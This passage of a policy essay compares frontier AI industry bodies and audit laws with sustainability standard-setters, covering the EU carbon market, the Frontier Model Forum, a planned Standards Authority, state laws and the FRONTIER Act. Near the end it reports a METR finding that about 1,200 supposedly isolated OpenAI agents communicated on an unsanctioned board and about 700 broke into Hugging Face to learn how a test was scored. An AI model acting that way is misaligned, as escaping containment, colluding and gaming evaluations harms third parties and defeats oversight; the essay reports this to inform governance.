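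In July 2026 the Commission proposed how the emissions market would use its share. According to the magazine Renewable Matter, companies would still surrender only allowances. The Commission would set aside up to 260 million allowances, auction them and use the proceeds to buy up to as many credits through a new facility. In return, the limit on emissions would fall more slowly from 2036, by 1.7 percent of a fixed amount each year instead of 2.7 percent.

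Unlike a company, a public buyer has no interest in finding the cheapest credit that supports a claim, but it would face the same uncertainty about baselines. Because the limit would fall more slowly, errors could raise total emissions. If the facility bought 260 million credits and only half of them represented real reductions, companies could emit 260 million tonnes more while projects abroad cut 130 million. Net emissions would rise by 130 million tonnes, and the EU would still report that it had met its target.

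Under the proposal, the Commission must report by 31 January 2033 on whether a credible supply of credits exists. If not, the limit returns to the faster path and no purchases take place. The EU would decide before anyone depended on the credits, which avoids the difficulty ICAO would face in expelling a major supplier. However, the review has no option for a partial relaxation, so if 100 million sound credits were available, the Commission would have to choose between the full relaxation and none.

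The preamble to the EU regulation that readmitted credits stresses competitiveness and cost, and governments including Italy's had pressed for more flexibility in 2025. Nothing in the record suggests that the EU readmitted them because their quality had improved. The savings are uncertain. The Environmental Defense Fund estimates that the EU would spend a total of €12 billion to €70 billion on credits, much of it outside Europe.

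Private crediting programmes could benefit from the change, although the regulation does not mention them. Under Article 6, two governments can agree on their own methods for counting emission cuts, so credits issued by Verra or Gold Standard could qualify if the host country authorised them and the EU's rules allowed it. Draft rules for the EU's levy on carbon-intensive imports would also recognise Article 6 credits used under a foreign carbon price, for up to 10 percent of a product's reported emissions (Fastmarkets, *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*, 2026). The European Parliament's environment committee called including these credits "premature and counterproductive".

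The Commission had planned further climate proposals for the end of 2026, and carbon market specialists expected them to specify which credits qualify. Semenova (2026), in *The EU has postponed the update to its environmental legislation until 2027*, reported in October that the Commission had postponed its post-2030 package until at least the first quarter of 2027. The rules on eligible credits will probably be delayed too, leaving the EU with a proposed number of credits to buy but no criteria for their quality.

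## Frontier AI industry bodies compared with sustainability standard-setters

The European Union could refuse private certificates because it had its own laws and inspectors. The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test frontier AI models before releasing them. The companies that build the models have organised much of the work on common safety practices themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum

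Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is a non-profit funded by its members. Only firms that build frontier models can join, so it has no equivalent of the FSC's environmental and social chambers. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI is a member.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes reports on methods its members share, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Forum and several charitable donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them. Competitors have good reason to share such warnings, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

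Cooperation is harder when safety measures slow a company down or cost it money. The Forum cannot order a member to submit a model for testing, delay a release or publish a bad result. It issues no certificate that it could withdraw. It also lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, which Lawfare describes as the distinguishing features of a supervised self-regulator.

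On the governance triangle, the Forum belongs in the firm corner with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared American chemical companies that were members of Responsible Care with non-members. They found no evidence that members had improved their environmental performance faster, and some evidence that they had improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no effective sanctions, so a company could benefit from membership without doing much.

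### From Hassabis's essay to a private plan

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body with more power than the Forum in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets.

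Industry would provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier.

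At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that he had already proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's essay, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured a stronger federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power from its first day to block a release, according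 to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the regulator would answer to the SEC. Developers had their own reasons to want such a regulator. In June, American export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a standing body with published tests would at least have been more predictable.

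The federal plan then stalled, according to an account from people familiar with the talks, relayed in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By that account, the White House had drafted an executive order, but it lost momentum after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

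On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December there was no public sign of a launch.

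### What the Authority would do

The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In 李's account, it would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, and it would decide which auditors were qualified to check them.

The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. Membership was also undecided. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that reports had not described any enforcement powers.

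Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the Authority's standards could cover them later if their models crossed the threshold. Three of the Forum's six best-known members, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, were not among the companies leading the plan.

The group had discussed possible leaders from both American parties, including Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano's two posts show how difficult it may be to find experts who know frontier models well but have no ties to their developers.

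### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Smith (2026), FINRA's head of complex investigations, told Congress that it is a not-for-profit organisation that supports the SEC in overseeing brokers. FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people.

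Federal law generally requires a broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can investigate, fine and expel its members. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that expulsion may shut a firm out of the securities industry. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions, and a broker can then go to court. An AI developer that disliked the planned Authority's decisions could apparently leave, as Mitr Phol left Bonsucro.

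Public supervision has also corrected FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. Dealers had too much influence over the NASD. It agreed to reserve at least half of its board seats for people from outside the industry. Nobody would have powers like the SEC's to investigate an Authority that answered only to its founders.

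Supervision has not made FINRA strict. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, thought FINRA's fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 should have qualified.

The same calculation would apply to AI. If releasing a model a month early were worth $200 million to a developer, a $5 million fine would not deter the developer, even if the regulator detected every breach. A ban on selling the model probably would, so Hassabis's compulsory second stage matters more than the voluntary first one.

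However, American courts limit what a private regulator can do without government review. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker under a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas on whether a similar regulator for AI would be constitutional. A voluntary Authority would largely avoid this problem because it would have no public power, but it would face the problem as soon as a law made its approval compulsory.

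### Six bodies compared

The table compares the three AI and financial bodies with the FSC, the RSPO and Verra. The entries for the Authority describe a plan that could still change.

| Body | Founders | Who votes | Funding | What the rules cover | Sanctions | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Environmental and social groups, timber traders and retailers | Economic, environmental and social members, a third each | First charities and governments, now mainly fees from certified companies | Logging, workers' and indigenous peoples' rights | Loss of certificate; cutting ties | Retailers and campaigners |
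| RSPO | Palm oil companies, their customers and WWF | Seven sectors; companies hold 75% | Mostly trade in certified oil | Forest clearing, labour, consent of communities | Suspension or expulsion | Consumer brands and NGOs |
| Verra | Business groups and a climate non-profit | No voting members; a board decides | Fees, mainly per tonne claimed | How to calculate emission cuts | Cancelled credits; suspended projects and auditors | Researchers, journalists and ICAO |
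| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Member companies | Member companies | Shared methods and exchange of information | None that bind a member | Governments and public concern |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Undecided | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money | Testing, incident reports, existing commitments, auditors' qualifications | Not announced | White House request to agree on standards; fear of accidents |
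| FINRA | Securities industry bodies, under federal law | Member firms elect some governors; public governors outnumber industry ones | Members' fees | Brokers' sales, trading and conduct | Fines, bans and expulsion | SEC supervision |

FINRA's board had a public majority in July 2026, as the table shows, but people from industry can still hold leading roles. In May 2026, its chairman was the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage group (FINRA, 2026).

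The number of companies paying for a standard-setter affects how easily it can punish one of them. If all of FINRA's members paid the same fee, expelling one would reduce its fee income by about 0.03 percent. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the Authority's costs equally, losing any one of them would remove a third of its funding. The RSPO would face a loss on that scale only if many growers left at once.

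Most of the Authority's reported tasks concern procedure, so its rules resemble ISO 14001 more than the FSC's standards. Reports on the Authority mention no level of danger at which a developer would have to keep a model off the market.

The Authority's power to qualify auditors would give it a role like that of Assurance Services International, which accredits the FSC's auditors. The Authority could improve audits by suspending careless auditors. But if developers controlled the Authority and also hired the auditors, a strict auditor would risk losing both its clients and its licence to work for anyone else.

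### Why start with industry

Developers know the most about how their models behave. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, agree that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Nguyen worked on this in government as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi as an adviser at the federal standards agency. According to Frazier's abstract, existing government systems are also not suited to detecting the risks or judging the developers' precautions.

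CAISI's recent history supports this. The administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that the centre was believed to have lost influence in power struggles within the administration.

The second advantage is speed. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than federal rulemaking. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months, partly because models soon score too well on old ones for the results to be informative. Private carbon programmes also moved quickly, but their speed came with overcrediting.

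A voluntary body also needs no statute, so the three companies could start exchanging incident reports under a contract while Congress was still debating a bill. Testing protocols that worked could later form the basis of a law, as private organic farming standards did in the United States. Companies could also find out which tests were useless before they became compulsory.

FINRA-style supervision would help a private body with antitrust law, which an agreement among competitors to slow development or hold back products could break. Courts have given financial self-regulators considerable protection because the SEC supervises them. Without a public supervisor, the Authority could probably publish safety tests without much risk, but it would have more trouble organising the slowdown that Hassabis mentioned.

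### The case against industry control

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to conclude that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. His position leaves room for a FINRA-like body under a strong public regulator. It is a stronger argument against the September plan, which would include only the narrow role.

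Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body reporting to the SEC could be a reasonable answer, but they compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies for their ratings, much as carbon developers pay their auditors. They also warn that a public majority on the board can become less independent as its members' interests change.

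Their remedy is to separate the money by purpose. No money from AI companies would go towards defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and research institutions and public-interest groups would do the evaluations. The early FSC shows that grants can get a standard-setter started without industry money, but its later reliance on fees shows how hard it is to keep one running on grants. An organisation funded by neither developers nor certified users would need a permanent public or charitable budget.

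Access is a separate problem. Evaluators now see models only when a developer allows it, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. Otherwise, a company that disliked an evaluator's findings could choose not to invite it back.

Outsiders could not easily check the results. Researchers exposed overcrediting by comparing forest projects with other land in public satellite images. But a test that shows how a model helps with a cyberattack may have to stay secret for security reasons, and an unreleased model is stored on the developer's own computers. The Authority would therefore have less reason to fear exposure than Verra did, unless it gave independent researchers access to both the tests and the models.

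Forests change slowly enough that a certificate can last for years with regular audits, but a developer can update an AI model or connect it to new tools within days of a test. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one moment. This is sensible, but it has the same weakness as ISO 14001, because a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model.

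In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules, not whether AI needs them. The charge is stronger against the September plan than against Hassabis's original essay, which proposed board seats for open-source developers.

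Leaving open models out of the first evaluations would save their developers some money, but could also deny them a say in the benchmarks that later determined whether they were covered. A review costing $5 million would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, but might stop a small developer that gives its model away. A threshold set by the largest companies could therefore burden small developers, as audit bills burden small tropical timber producers. But a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release may matter more than it does for a model the developer can switch off.

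Critics also fear that a voluntary scheme would delay legislation. In *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins (2026) says AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants public power and a place for workers and civil society. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that standards must be mandatory and that government must have final say. It says developers have backslid on voluntary safety commitments over the past year.

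Evidence from sustainability standards does not settle whether private rules delay public ones. Austria dropped its compulsory timber label and paid for a voluntary scheme, but it did so under pressure from exporters. The EU passed its deforestation law partly because certification had proved insufficient, but that was three decades after the FSC's founding assembly. With AI, the White House asked for private agreement first, so the companies did not stop a law that was about to pass. They could still cite an Authority later as a reason for Congress not to act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but said there must be a clear roadmap to compulsory ones.

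### Whether anyone plays the retailers' part

Unlike B&Q with timber, buyers of frontier AI do not yet have a certificate to insist on. But the members of Britain's 1995 Group promised to buy well-managed timber before the FSC existed, so AI buyers could in principle make a similar commitment without waiting for a certificate.

Business customers already ask software suppliers for audits when their own data is at stake. Many insist on a SOC 2 report, for which the supplier pays an accounting firm to examine its controls over matters such as security. Corporate buyers can therefore make an audit a condition of sale even when no law requires one. But a bank that buys an AI service cares most about leaks of its data, and much less about whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen.

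Some buyers prefer fewer restrictions. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said it had used a Chinese model to fight an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models got in the way, according to a story that Kahn lists in his newsletter. A stricter safety standard can therefore drive away even customers with good reasons for wanting fewer restrictions, whereas FSC certification does not make wood less useful to the buyer.

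The closest counterparts to the DIY chains are probably the cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out models from several developers, and each could refuse to list a model that lacks a certificate. But Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google also sells its own models. B&Q could drop a timber supplier without losing money on shares in that supplier. Cloud companies also cannot stop a customer from downloading an open model and running it elsewhere.

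Banks have put more pressure on the government than on their suppliers. Claims Journal reports that the Treasury's plan was partly meant to satisfy Wall Street firms that wanted to reduce the cybersecurity risks from AI. A large bank could use its contracts to require its AI suppliers to reduce these risks, but this would give it little protection against attackers using another developer's model, so a law covering every developer would serve it better.

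Insurers have a more direct reason to check, because they pay when something goes wrong. One American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for AI agents to audits against a standard it wrote. Other insurers have moved to avoid covering AI risks, which removes their reason to check. Since January 2026 they have been able to use standard American policy wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI.

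Even a willing insurer would carry only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of damage, a developer is insured for $1 billion, and better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, the safeguards would save the insurer $5 million a year and everyone else about $495 million. The insurer would therefore not pay or press for safeguards costing more than $5 million a year, although precautions costing $250 million a year would be worth it to society.

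Investors can lose money from an accident, but they also gain from an early release. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private but were considering selling shares to the public. Listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and their shareholders can put forward resolutions, though Home Depot's experience with timber suggests that resolutions change company policy slowly.

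## Private auditors and standards in AI law

Lawmakers can require outside checks that customers, insurers and investors have not asked for. In 2026 Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws on private audits of AI, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire a private verifier. The European Union already lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act.

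### How an independent verification organisation works

Most of the American proposals rely on an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers against safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version of the idea "regulatory markets".

Suppose a legislature decides that no AI model may give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, but leaves the choice of tests to others. A public agency examines applicants' methods and independence and licenses three independent verification organisations (IVOs). One has biologists question the model, another runs thousands of automated prompts, and the third focuses on how the developer screens its users. A developer picks one, pays its fee and gives it access to the model. The IVO tests the model, asks for changes and issues a certificate once it is satisfied.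 The agency can withdraw the licence of an IVO that approves dangerous models.

An IVO would both choose its own tests and apply them, whereas in forest certification the FSC writes a standard and other firms inspect against it. IVOs would therefore compete on how strict their rules are, as well as on price. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Public comparison by NGOs and the British government pushed weaker forest labels to improve, so the effect of competition among IVOs would probably depend on how closely the agency compared their work.

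Supporters of private oversight disagree about whether developers should have to take part. Under Hadfield's proposal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers must pay for oversight from a licensed private regulator. The policy writer Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision, is voluntary. Developers that join gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

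Under the voluntary version, people harmed by an AI model bear part of the cost. If a developer expects misuse claims of $30 million a year and can avoid them by spending $10 million on certification, it saves $20 million. The injured people lose the $30 million they would have recovered, unless certification prevents the injuries.

### Connecticut, California and Illinois

Connecticut's governor signed a broad online safety law in May 2026, according to the audit firm BABL AI. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, while a policy institute evaluates the results. The four-year pilot begins in July 2027. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that companies can earn seals of approval.

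The Connecticut pilot is voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI says a certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The evaluators will face the same difficulty as researchers who study certified forests, because companies that volunteer may already be the careful ones.

An early version of California's SB 813, described in an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, offered developers a much larger reward for meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. It would have shielded them from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they harm. A narrower version without the shield passed, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, although the essay says that the bill failed.

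A draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would have created a standards and safety commission. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups advise the agency but have no vote, so companies have less formal power than in the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil.

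SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury could hear that a developer had passed and still find it negligent. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself make a company liable. Developers therefore have only a small incentive to take part.

California regulates auditors more firmly. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered AI audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.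 OpenAI supported them and called for mandatory national requirements.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no such requirement. The Illinois law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. The group also reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which could lead to a bill in 2027.

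### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), federal bill H.R. 9925, has two levels of private checking. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To count as a large developer, a company must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending.

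The bill would require every large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its own framework. As under ISO 14001, the company would write much of what the auditor checks, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

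Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including safeguards for models they use only internally. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If a developer received a report on 1 March, it would have to answer any recommendations by 15 March, and the IVO would have a week to give its opinion of the answer. By 31 March the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

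The standard is loose because a developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass even if a $100 million precaution could halve the risk. The comparison also depends on forecast benefits, which an auditor cannot observe, just as it cannot observe a carbon project's baseline. A developer that predicted larger benefits could justify greater risks.

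The bill penalizes failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file reports. It does not directly penalize rejecting the IVO's recommendations, though the Commerce Department could require corrective action through its rules. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one.

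Fines could reach $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. If a month's head start were worth $200 million, a developer could profit from releasing a model without the required IVO and paying $30 million in fines. Breaking an emergency order for a month would cost it $300 million, so the larger fine would deter it.

The bill would also stop states from newly requiring developers to undergo audits for catastrophic risk, publish information about that risk or report incidents. Its sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as a target. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this limit on states and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. If the department licensed no IVO, very large developers would not have to hire one, because the one-year deadline starts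 only when the department first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on a client. They would still need the annual compliance audit.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with four colleagues. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the four, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and referral to two committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

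In November, three other House members released a separate outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society commented. The experts published the code in July 2025, and the Commission and the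 member states endorsed it the following month.

Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the law. Those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the law, whether or not they signed, up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

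The code's safety chapter generally requires outside evaluators to test a model, as well as the developer. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, so the EU code has the same weakness as the American IVO proposals. The second exception also gives a developer that wants to avoid outside testing a reason not to search hard.

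Technical standards would have a stronger effect than the code. CEN and CENELEC, two private European bodies whose members are national standards organisations, write standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The authorities would then have to show why the company fell short.

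Relying on these bodies has already caused delay. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. The Commission could move faster with the code of practice because it ran the drafting itself and could have imposed its own rules if the experts had failed.

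The table sets these laws against the modes of incorporation that governments have used for timber, biofuels and carbon credits.

| Law or bill | Must the developer take part? | What a private check or standard achieves | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | No | Helps the company in court | Recognition as evidence |
| California SB 813 | No | Counts in court but does not decide the case | Recognition as evidence |
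| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Nothing further for the developer | None; the state regulates auditors directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers from 2028 | Fulfils a legal duty | None; the state requires an audit without adopting a private standard |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, above its thresholds | Fulfils a legal duty and can trigger an emergency order | Eligibility list of licensed IVOs |
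| EU code of practice | No, but it must comply with the Act | Helps to demonstrate compliance | Recognition as evidence |
| EU technical standards | No, but it must comply with the Act | Creates a presumption of compliance | Recognition as evidence |

The FRONTIER Act would also make developers comply with frameworks they write themselves. This resembles copying a private standard into law, except that the company could later rewrite its framework if it published its reasons for any major change. Public rules would set minimum requirements.

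### Outside checks so far

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has already carried out investigations similar to the work IVOs would do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

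This investigation required records of the agents' conversations and reasoning, which outsiders could not have reconstructed from the damage to Hugging Face. Kelley reports that Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act because of the incident.

METR's next review shows how much a developer can keep from the public even when it cooperates. Anthropic gave METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

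METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator can therefore disagree publicly with a company that controls its access. But readers cannot check the strongest evidence for METR's estimate, and companies that refuse such reviews may have more to hide than those that allow them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could see the unredacted report and decide whether a redaction was too broad.

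In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

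The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts do not establish who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish careless handling of secrets, but it can also use secrecy rules against staff who tell an evaluator something embarrassing. If an evaluator cannot tell these cases apart, employees may stop talking to it. The FRONTIER Act would entitle IVOs to speak to a developer's staff, but the sponsors' summary lists no protection for employees who are dismissed afterwards. Connecticut's law does protect whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to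 BABL AI.

### Whether developers would hire lenient referees

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. California's SB 813 bars IVOs from accepting fees that depend on the result of an assessment. The FRONTIER Act applies the same ban to its annual compliance audits, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. Such a ban stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer can still move to a more lenient firm the next year, which was the main pressure on auditors in the Gujarat experiment and in carbon markets.

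The Transparency Coalition points to financial auditing as a model and notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen had approved those books for years, and it collapsed only after Enron's shareholders had lost their money. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, which suggests that it did not think auditors' concern for their reputation was enough.

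The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the agency caught enough lenient IVOs. The chance of detection would have to exceed:

added chance of losing the client × that client's share of the IVO's income

If a strict report makes an IVO 40 percentage points more likely to lose a client, an IVO with ten equal clients loses an expected 4 percent of its income by being strict with one of them, so a detection rate above 4 percent would deter leniency. With two equal clients, the rate would have to exceed 20 percent. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would probably contain only a handful of companies, so most IVOs would depend heavily on one or two of them. A shortage of IVOs would help in one respect, because a developer would have fewer alternatives if it dismissed a strict one.

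Accidents would rarely reveal a careless IVO. If an IVO wrongly approved ten models, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster, there would be about a 90 percent chance of no disaster in ten years. Fathom says competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes, but when disasters are this rare, a good safety record would show very little about a verifier, so someone would have to check its work before anything went wrong.

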